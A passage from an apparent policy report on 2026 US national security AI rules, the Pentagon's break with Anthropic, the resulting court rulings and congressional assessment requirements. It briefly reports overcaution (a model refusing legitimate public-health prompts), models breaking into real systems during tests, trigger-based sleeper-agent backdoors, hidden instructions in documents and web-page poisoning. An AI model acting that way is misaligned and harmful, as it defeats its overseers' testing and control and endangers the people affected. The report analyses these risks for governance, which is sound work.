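| Prohibited uses | Nine kinds, some of them conditional | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A definition and a list; agencies check every use | No such category |
| Assessment before use | Written, with benefits weighed against risks | None specified; joint risk strategy to follow |
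| Testing | Realistic tests for high-impact uses, with independent evaluation where practicable | "Rigorous" measures for AI in general; standard methods to follow |
| Automation bias | Training and procedures to prevent overreliance | Training on AI's capabilities and limitations |
| Human responsibility | Clear accountability for AI-based decisions; senior approval for significant risks | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable |
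| Monitoring | Regular monitoring and periodic human review | Systems must be controllable, which includes monitoring |
| Waivers | For a safeguard, up to a year, renewable; annual public count | For a contract with a supplier that breaks the policy, up to a year; no public count |
| Records | Annual inventory of high-impact uses; public reports where possible | Reporting rules left to a later policy |

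The old memorandum allowed waivers for skipping a safeguard, while Memorandum 11 allows them for keeping a supplier that has repeatedly acted against the policy. Memorandum 11 has no procedure for skipping a test because it doesn't yet require any tests.

The new rules are broader in one respect, because Memorandum 11 requires all adopted AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, whereas the old safeguards were mandatory only for high-impact uses and for decisions about federal staff. A headquarters could not avoid the new requirement by arguing that its chatbot was not the "principal basis" for a decision. But an inspector would find it much harder to show a breach than under the old framework, when the inspector could check whether the written risk assessment existed.

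The most striking omission is probably the presidential rule against automating nuclear decisions. Removing it does not authorise anyone to automate them, and other policies may still forbid it. The condition on AI estimates of civilian casualties is also gone, which matters for more everyday military work.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate, fairly favourable assessments by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer. Horowitz finds more continuity than change because both Trump's and Biden's memoranda hold people in the chain of command responsible. Nguyen sees a change in who does the testing. Biden's policy sent frontier models to a civilian standards body, while Trump's has national security agencies build their own testing methods and a test range. These agencies can test on secret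 data and real missions, which a civilian body often cannot, but they are also the models' customers and may be reluctant to publish poor results.

### Controllability and steerability

Memorandum 11 defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Requiring robustness suits a general-purpose model better than the older demand for "explicit, well-defined uses", because staff will give such a model tasks nobody planned for.

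Controllability means that people can watch how a system works and what it produces, and can correct it when necessary. On a loose reading, the intelligence chatbot would be controllable if the headquarters logged every summary and could switch the chatbot off. On a stricter reading, staff would also need to know when a summary was wrong, and they can find a missing source warning only by going back to the reports. The definition sets no time limit for correction, so an agent that deletes the only copy of a file might count as controllable because somebody can stop it afterwards, even though nobody can recover the file.

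Steerability means that people can shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives they set. For example, if the headquarters instructs the chatbot to repeat every source's reliability rating, and it does so for 970 of 1,000 test reports, it has followed the instruction 97% of the time. Whether that is enough depends on the use, and the memorandum gives no threshold. It is also unclear what "internal" adds. Instructions and fine-tuning both change a model's behaviour, but testers usually observe only its outputs. The backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* behaved well until a trigger appeared in the prompt.

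A steerable model can still be unsafe. If it follows every instruction well, it will also follow one that an enemy has hidden in a document. Testers therefore need to measure both how well a model obeys its operators and how well it ignores instructions from anyone else. A system can also be controllable without being steerable, such as a program that any staff member can shut down but nobody can redirect.

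### The documents due in September and October

Most of the missing detail was due by 3 September, 90 days after the memorandum, or by 3 October, 120 days after it. The table lists the documents and actions most directly relevant to approval.

| Document or action | Deadline in 2026 | Public record by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | No revision made public |
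| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September | No clear confirmation |
| Classified annex | 3 September | Not intended for the public |
| Roadmap for secure computing and an AI test range | 3 September | No clear confirmation |
| Faster purchasing of models from several suppliers | 3 October | No clear confirmation |
| Joint strategy for risk management and security | 3 October | No clear confirmation |
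| Standard methods for testing and evaluation | 3 October | No clear confirmation |
| Training curriculum | 3 October | No clear confirmation |

Agencies may still have met the deadlines. White House officials review the joint strategy and the testing methods before publication, and some of the methods may be classified. Agencies can also change their purchasing procedures without publishing anything.

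The governance policy matters most because it comes closest to replacing the 2024 framework. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, must write it with OMB and keep it consistent "to the extent appropriate" with M-25-21, OMB's civilian guidance. That guidance requires impact assessments, testing before deployment and continued monitoring for high-impact uses, so several of the old safeguards could return, but the qualifier allows the committee to omit any of them. The 2024 framework lapsed immediately, while the new policy was due within 90 days. If officials had not issued it by 5 December, national security agencies had by then gone six months without government-wide rules of this kind.

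Agencies' own policies probably fill part of the gap. Memorandum 11 directs agencies to update these policies after the new guidance appears, which implies that the existing policies stay in effect until then. A program manager may have to ask the agency's lawyers whether a written risk assessment is still mandatory.

### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that slow approval is dangerous. In a speech reported by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers to data sharing, authorization, testing and contracting now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Memorandum 11 says that earlier bureaucracy kept advanced technology from troops while competitors deployed their own.

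Cybersecurity provides the best evidence for this view. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, a military that takes six months to approve a model will defend its networks with one that can complete tasks about 40% as long as the newest model can. With a 30-day approval, the figure is about 86%. Other countries can also use newer models. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official quoted by Klare, thinks China may be closer to its own equivalent of Mythos than many US policymakers hope.

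Staff also want generative AI, as the rapid growth of GenAI.mil shows, and those without an approved tool may turn to public chatbots. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents faster adoption as a response to "surging demand". Even some supporters of stricter oversight welcomed Memorandum 11. *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, which Rocco wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the update of military AI policies and the plans to recruit technical staff.

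Whether delay is worse than imperfect alignment depends on the task. More testing is worthwhile if the chance that it catches a serious flaw, multiplied by the harm it prevents, exceeds the benefit lost by waiting. For example, a new model might save office staff 10,000 hours a day, and 60 more days of testing might have a 5% chance of catching such a flaw. The delay would lose 600,000 hours of savings, so it would be justified only if the flaw would waste more than 12 million hours. If the same model ranked targets and saved 100 hours a day, the delay would lose 6,000 hours, and a 5% chance of preventing a strike like the one in Minab would more than justify it.

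In a war, a delay can also lead to deaths, so testing is not always the safer choice for targeting. But the strategy ranks risks the same way for office work and combat. The evidence for deploying models quickly is persuasive for network defence and routine administration. It is much weaker for targeting, where the Pentagon has not published figures showing that newer models improve decisions.

### The critics' case

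Civil liberties groups object that the administration removed specific protections before it had replacements. The privacy organisation EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Memorandum 11 refers to constitutional rights but gives agencies little guidance on protecting them. EPIC also criticises wording about the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional protections extend to many noncitizens. The memorandum separately requires respect for the Constitution and the law, so it does not remove anyone's rights, but it does give officials less reason to consider noncitizens when writing procedures.

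Even commentators who like the policy see its enforcement as a weakness. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the bans on censorship and unauthorized surveillance among the clearest in any US AI policy document, but notes that no dedicated body enforces them, so commanders and agency heads must police themselves. Horowitz approves of making them accountable, but doubts that everyone will trust this administration to carry out the policy and wants Congress to continue overseeing it.

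The best evidence against accepting imperfect alignment comes from incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real systems during tests. The companies disclosed them between July and September, too late to inform the January strategy. The incidents do not establish a failure rate, but they show that a badly aligned model can cause harm outside its assigned task, which an assessment of its usefulness for that task would not reveal.

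The frontier model review has critics on opposing sides. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street think tank predicts a system "more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian body to govern AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation praises Memorandum 11 but says that a rulebook cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions that leave companies uncertain. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that lawmakers called the approach "ad-hoc".

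Semafor's less suspicious explanation is that the government has little to hide because methods for evaluating these models are still immature. That may be true of the tests. The government also has a good reason to keep test tasks secret, since developers could train their models on them and adversaries could learn what the NSA looks for. But neither point justifies secrecy about which models the review covers, who decides, how long a decision can take and how a company can challenge it, because the government could publish all of that without revealing any tests.

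## Who decides permitted uses: contracts between armed forces and AI companies

The company that built a model may prohibit a headquarters from using it for a particular task, even after testers have approved the model and an official has authorized it. In February 2026, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over two such limits. They disagreed about whether a supplier may set limits stricter than the law, though neither claimed a right to break the law.

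### Three places to put a limit

A supplier that does not want the intelligence chatbot to choose targets without a person's approval can write this limit into the contract. Both sides then have to agree to any change, though the US government can usually end a contract for its own convenience and negotiate another. A court can enforce the limit, but only if the supplier learns that somebody has broken it.

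The supplier can also rely on its usage policy, which lists prohibited uses of its model. The supplier writes this policy alone and can revise it for ordinary customers. The policy binds an armed force only through a contract, so the two sides can agree on a special version or drop it. An "any lawful use" clause overrides the policy by letting the government use the model for anything the law allows.

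Finally, the supplier can train the model to refuse certain requests, such as an officer's request for a target. No lawyer has to be involved in the refusal. The model can still answer a cleverly worded prompt that it should refuse, or refuse a legitimate one. In 2025, the public version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. An "any lawful use" clause does not change how a model behaves, so a military that wants fewer refusals also needs a differently trained model.

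| Place | Who can change the limit | What happens when a user crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Both sides together | Nothing, unless the supplier finds out and objects |
| Usage policy | The supplier, subject to any contract that fixes the terms | Nothing, unless the supplier finds out and objects |
| Trained refusals | The supplier, or a buyer who holds the weights and may fine-tune them | The model usually declines |

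The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how usage restrictions worked for Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers. The usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see the Pentagon's prompts. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. The restrictions therefore depended on the Pentagon and its contractors abiding by the contract.

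Anthropic's restrictions were also narrower than the publicity suggested. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person's decision. Under these terms, an officer could have asked Claude which depot to strike and then ordered the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that even if Claude had played a part in the Minab strike, that use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

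### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Both exclusions applied throughout this period.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two exclusions. Amodei said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he mainly argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records, too many for its staff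 to read together, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged drafts from December to early March. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Michael still had a practical point, because a commander with 90 seconds to decide would not have time to call the company.

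Hegseth's January strategy then required "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might cut off its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

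On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

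The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban on contractors.

### Two designations and two courts

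On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
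| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction in March that also blocked the orders of 27 February. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. According to MeriTalk, the two rulings together meant that Anthropic lost its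 Pentagon work but could still serve other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude, but not in their Pentagon work.

In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and does not cover openly insisting on a contract term. Michael's four-page memorandum, the main statement of the government's reasons, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

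The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in September under the broader 2018 act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the act requires no bad motive because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, but it rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulating AI.

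### Could Anthropic have interfered with Claude?

The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on Pentagon systems. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it.

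Katsas accepted this concern, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon cannot use an old version forever. The Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform certain national security functions, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In effect, the majority thought that Anthropic might train the model to follow limits the Pentagon had rejected in a contract.

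A supplier could technically build refusals or sabotage into a new version of its model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, which should reveal a model that openly refuses orders. They could easily miss one that behaves badly only after a rare trigger, like those in *Sleeper Agents*. But any supplier could plant such a trigger, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so the case against Anthropic in particular rested on its conduct. Refusing a contract term in public is weak evidence that a company would secretly sabotage its product, since a saboteur would do better to accept the term and stay quiet. It is better evidence that the company might build open refusals into a later model, which testers have a good chance of finding.

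Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, argued that the verbs around "manipulate" in the 2018 act, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deceptive acts, not the open enforcement of a contract. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words indicate which threats it had in mind.

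On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree. Morse bases this forecast on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in the executive's favour, but three cases are weak evidence.

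### The move to other suppliers

In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that fell at the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that the transition was about 90% complete. He said Maven had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month. By early October, the Pentagon was saying it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

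Replacing one supplier took about seven months, during a war and under strong pressure from senior leaders. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He gave no test results, and speed and popularity do not show whether a model keeps source warnings in its summaries. The change may also have altered the advice officers received, since models differed in the nuclear benchmark.

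### What OpenAI and the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic and published extracts. Under the agreement, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would provide the models only through the cloud and run its own safety software.

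These terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's exclusions, but the limit on weapons is weaker. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so a limit that applies only where policy requires human control would allow them, whereas Anthropic's exclusion ruled them out. If OpenAI's software can block a request, however, OpenAI kept a technical safeguard that Anthropic did not have on Claude Gov. In an internal memorandum leaked to The Information, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was writing as a competitor who had just lost the business, and outsiders cannot test his judgement because they cannot see the system.

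In May 2026, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies. The January strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in all such contracts, so these presumably have one. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But a company can accept the clause and still obtain promises about monitoring, refusals or how long the Pentagon may keep an old version of a model. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the eight companies have equally strong safeguards, or any beyond those the law requires.

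### The argument for government control

Hegseth and his supporters argue roughly as follows:

1. Voters can remove the politicians who direct the armed forces, and commanders answer to those politicians. Nobody elects a company's executives.
2. The Constitution, Congress and the law of war already limit what the armed forces may do.
3. A supplier that can withhold or alter a vital tool, or attach conditions to it, can disrupt an operation even if it means no harm.
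4. The armed forces should therefore accept no limits on use beyond the law.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* particularly emphasizes the third premise. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

The first premise is persuasive for decisions such as whether to attack a depot. If a supplier could veto individual strikes, officers would answer to a company that knows little about the operation and bears no responsibility for its result. Anthropic accepted this, and Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But declining in advance to sell a product for one purpose is different from commanding an operation.

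The second premise is weaker, because "lawful" covers a great deal where Congress has not passed a law. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. Pentagon lawyers are also the first to decide whether a use is lawful, and a supplier that cannot see the prompts cannot contest their decision. An "any lawful use" clause therefore gives the executive branch most of the power to set limits, while voters and Congress have influence only later and only over what they can see.

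The third premise depends on engineering. It holds for a model that the supplier hosts and can switch off. Once Claude Gov was installed, the premise held only for the supply of new versions.

Even if all three premises hold, they justify only buying from another supplier, which the Pentagon was always free to do. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. Designating a supplier a national security risk also assumes that its product is dangerous even when subcontractors use it. Katsas held that the Pentagon could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. That saved time, but the designation also affected companies that were not involved in the dispute. Over a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns, and the company estimated that the combined measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

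### The argument for a developer's right to decline

Anthropic's position can be set out in the same way:

1. A developer learns from training and testing where its model fails, and a buyer may not know this.
2. In some uses, a failure could kill people or violate their rights before anyone corrected it.
3. A company may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe, if it says so openly and the buyer can go elsewhere.
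4. A developer may therefore exclude such uses from its contracts.

The first premise is well supported in the case of autonomous weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that his proposals came from knowledge of the models' "edge cases, and failure modes". But developers do not know everything relevant. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and military testers can try a model on secret data and real equipment. The best evidence would combine what developers and military testers know.

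The premise fits surveillance less well. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect more than its user intended, which is a concern about reliability, but he worried mainly that AI would make mass surveillance work well. A developer has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow, so its objection on that point is one of conscience. The company may act on that objection, but its technical knowledge gives officials no extra reason to agree.

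The third premise depends on competition. If one company has by far the best model, its usage policy works almost like a law that nobody voted for. If there are several good suppliers, a refusal causes the armed forces some delay and expense. Competition also makes refusals less effective as a safeguard. After Anthropic declined, OpenAI reached its agreement within hours, so the Pentagon could still pursue the two excluded uses, though not with Anthropic's model.

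Companies often decline business, and a government that is turned down can buy elsewhere. It is a different matter if the government can threaten the company's other customers. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, argues that the September ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a supply chain risk. A supplier that fears being designated a risk may keep quiet about its model's weaknesses, and testers would then lose the knowledge that made its advice valuable.

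A contract could use the developer's knowledge of its model without giving the developer a permanent veto. The developer would have to disclose known failures, and any limit based on unreliability would end once the model passed an agreed test. Suppose the contract bars a model from selecting targets alone until testers show that it makes fewer than one wrong choice in 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 independent trials without an error would be enough to lift the limit, provided the trials resembled real combat. Testing could not settle the surveillance exclusion, because the objection to surveillance would apply even if the model worked perfectly. That decision is better left to Congress than to either party to the contract.

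### The rule against supplier interference

Trump turned the Pentagon's position into a general rule when he signed Memorandum 11, three months after the break. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

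The rule is a sensible protection against a sudden shutdown. Engineers can check whether a supplier has remote access to a system, and they can run a local copy that keeps working if the supplier shuts down its servers. The rule rightly applies to friendly companies as much as hostile ones, because even a friendly supplier can go bankrupt or suffer a cyberattack.

The rule is harder to apply to the three kinds of limit. A usage policy like Anthropic's gives the supplier no technical power to block uses, but a contract that lets the supplier end the licence after a breach might count as a capability to prevent use. A trained refusal could count as degrading the system, even though the model already had it when delivered. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the company hosts its own model and runs its own safety software, which would seem to give it the kind of capability the rule forbids, unless the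 contract restricts how OpenAI may use that capability.

No contract clause can fully cover new versions of a model. A supplier can promise not to make hidden changes, but each new version differs from the old one in billions of parameters, and no tester can list what each difference does. A requirement for "knowledge and approval" may therefore mean only that an official approved a version because it passed the usual tests.

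The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, lists the provision among its main points for suppliers. "Repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal in negotiations is not enough to show a pattern, but the memorandum does not define what counts as one. Its policies also require AI to be reliable and controllable, so in principle an agency could use the provision against a company that kept supplying unreliable models.

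Officials can waive the rule for up to a year for purposes such as testing or sharing threat intelligence. They must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. A waiver could let an agency keep working with a supplier like Anthropic on cybersecurity while excluding it from combat systems. That would be a narrower response than the orders of 27 February.

### One supplier or several

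Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model may change every month. Memorandum 11 likewise directs agencies to buy from several suppliers. This also protects them when a model becomes unavailable for reasons other than a contract dispute. In June, for example, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

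Suppose the Pentagon relies on one supplier, which has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If it instead used three independent suppliers, each with the same risk, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1%, but the chance of losing at least one would rise to about 27%. Using several suppliers therefore makes disruptions more frequent but greatly reduces the risk of losing all service, as long as the remaining models can take over the work.

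One supplier's model can replace another's only if somebody has tested it on the same work. Testing one model on 20 kinds of task takes 600,000 clean trials, so testing three would take 1.8 million. Grading them would take 150,000 hours, or a year's work for about 75 people, and every new version would require repeating at least some of this work. Without this testing, the Pentagon would have three suppliers but no proven replacement for any of them.

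The headquarters can save most of the effort by preparing tested backups only for critical tasks. Staff who use a chatbot for travel forms can switch to an untested alternative and put up with some errors. For two critical tasks, such as summarising intelligence and checking target files, testers could prepare a main model and a backup. That would take 120,000 trials and 10,000 hours of grading, about a year's work for five people. The headquarters would also need to rehearse the switch, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

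Using two models on the same task can also reveal errors. If each drops a crucial warning from 1% of summaries and their mistakes are independent, both will drop it in only one of every 10,000 summaries. But developers train their models on much of the same web text, so the mistakes probably overlap. If the second model misses 30% of the warnings that the first one drops, both fail in 0.3% of summaries, 30 times as often as if their mistakes were independent. An adversary who poisons widely used web pages might affect both models.

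Having several suppliers does little to settle who decides permitted uses. It weakens each company's bargaining power, so the Pentagon can more easily insist on "any lawful use". If suppliers prohibited different uses, staff would have to know which model they were allowed to use for each task, or they could pick the model with the fewest limits.

Contracts can reduce dependence on any one supplier more directly. The Pentagon could obtain the right to run the last delivered version for a fixed period after a contract ends, along with help moving to a rival supplier. A year would be reasonable, since replacing Claude took about seven months. The supplier could no longer cause a sudden shutdown, and the Pentagon would have less reason to treat a refusal as an emergency. Both would still have to agree whether the supplier's exclusions applied during that year.

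## What the US Congress requires and what it can see

A statute binds the Pentagon until it expires or Congress changes it, whereas a new defence secretary can renegotiate a contract and a new president can rescind a memorandum. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, and Basumallik and colleagues note that many promote faster adoption. Its main provisions on overseeing advanced models in general, sections 1533 and 1535, require officials to form groups, write standards and report to Congress, but do not ban any use. Their effect therefore depends on what those officials write and how closely Congress follows up.

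### The assessment framework in section 1533

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Pentagon to set up a cross-functional team to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team, so the CDAO, which deploys commercial models across the department, will also lead the work on how to assess them. The other members come from the armed services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the offices for information technology, research and purchasing. The section does not name the director of operational test and evaluation, who provides independent testing, though the secretary may add members.

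The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, rules for documenting how a model was developed, and time periods for validating it. It must also cover compliance with "ethical principles", which the section does not specify, so the team could use the five principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 or write new ones.

The Pentagon may use other agencies' assessments to meet the framework's requirements. For example, it could accept a civilian agency's results on a model's hacking ability, but it would still need to test for itself whether an intelligence chatbot keeps warnings about sources in its summaries.

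The team must also create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI. This could help with uses that no office has assessed, such as an officer asking the intelligence chatbot which depot to strike. But the section does not specify whether approval must come before the first use, or how officials would find out about a use that nobody submitted.

The depth of each assessment is to depend on "ultimate use case-based risk", which the section does not define. A headquarters might register its chatbot as a tool for summarising reports. The risk looks low if the "ultimate" use is the summary, but if it is the decision that the summary leads to, the chatbot is high-risk whenever its summaries end up in target files. The second reading fits the word "ultimate" better, but assessors would have to follow the chatbot's output through several offices.

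Section 1533 does not prevent the Pentagon from using a system before its assessment or after a poor result. Congress did not set a minimum score, which Basumallik and colleagues find understandable because a standard written into law is hard to adjust. But they think Congress should have given more guidance on the undefined terms.

### The 500-user threshold

The Pentagon must assess every "major artificial intelligence system". U.S. Congress set three conditions for this label, and a system must meet all of them:

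- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or other work of the department, such as personnel management.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.

Systems that serve only for research, development or testing do not count until the Pentagon deploys them for operational use.

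The number of users is a poor measure of how much harm a system can do. If 40 officers in a targeting cell used a model to rank 200 buildings a day, they would rank 73,000 in a year, but the model would have too few users to count as major. A chatbot that helps 5,000 clerks with personnel files would count as major if a breach of those files could do serious harm. Secrecy makes this worse, because the most sensitive programmes tend to restrict access to a few people. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the threshold may leave out some of the most powerful systems in the most consequential roles.

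It is also unclear how to count users. If ten headquarters each have 60 people using a chatbot based on the same model, the Pentagon could count one system with 600 users or ten systems with 60 each. A commander who reads the chatbot's summaries but never opens it may not count as a user. An operator who supervises 600 AI agents presumably counts as one user.

The only oversight that small systems avoid is the guaranteed assessment with a deadline. They still need an authorization to operate, and the law of war still applies to any strike they influence. The team could also apply its framework to them, since its duties cover models "currently used" by the department without mentioning a number of users.

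The threshold does keep the work manageable. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI use cases by February 2026. If one person needed three months to assess each, the Pentagon would need about 160 people to assess them all in the seven months between the framework's deadline and the assessment deadline. Congress could limit the work more safely by keeping the threshold for office software and dropping it for any system that identifies, describes or ranks targets.

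### Deadlines and the pace of new models

| Deadline | Requirement | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Set up the steering committee on advanced AI | 1535 |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the cross-functional team | 1533 |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose offices to lead on particular kinds of AI use | 1533 |
| 31 January 2027 | Send the steering committee's report to Congress | 1535 |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 1533 |
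| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | 1533 |

The framework is due more than 17 months after the act became law, and the assessments seven months after that. GenAI.mil opened the same month the act became law, so its models could be in service for two years before the first compulsory assessment.

If OpenAI kept up its pace from July to November 2026, it would release about three more leading models before the framework is due and about six before the assessment deadline. The Pentagon aims to field such models within 30 days. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held from the act's passage, those tasks would be about 13 times as long when the framework is due and about 37 times as long by the assessment deadline.

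An assessment from December 2027 could describe a model that the supplier replaces in January 2028. The team could solve this by using the framework's "time periods for validating" models to require a new assessment after every major update, but the law sets only one deadline for the assessments and does not require the Pentagon to repeat them.

Congress had reasons to allow so much time. The team has to agree on standards for uses that range from payroll to targeting, and Basumallik and colleagues acknowledge that Congress sometimes gives agencies unrealistically short deadlines. But the Pentagon is buying models without waiting for the framework. Memorandum 11 ordered faster purchasing procedures by 3 October 2026, eight months before the framework is due, and it is unclear how the two efforts will fit together. An interim framework for the riskiest uses would have been a better compromise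 than a single deadline for all uses.

### The steering committee on advanced AI

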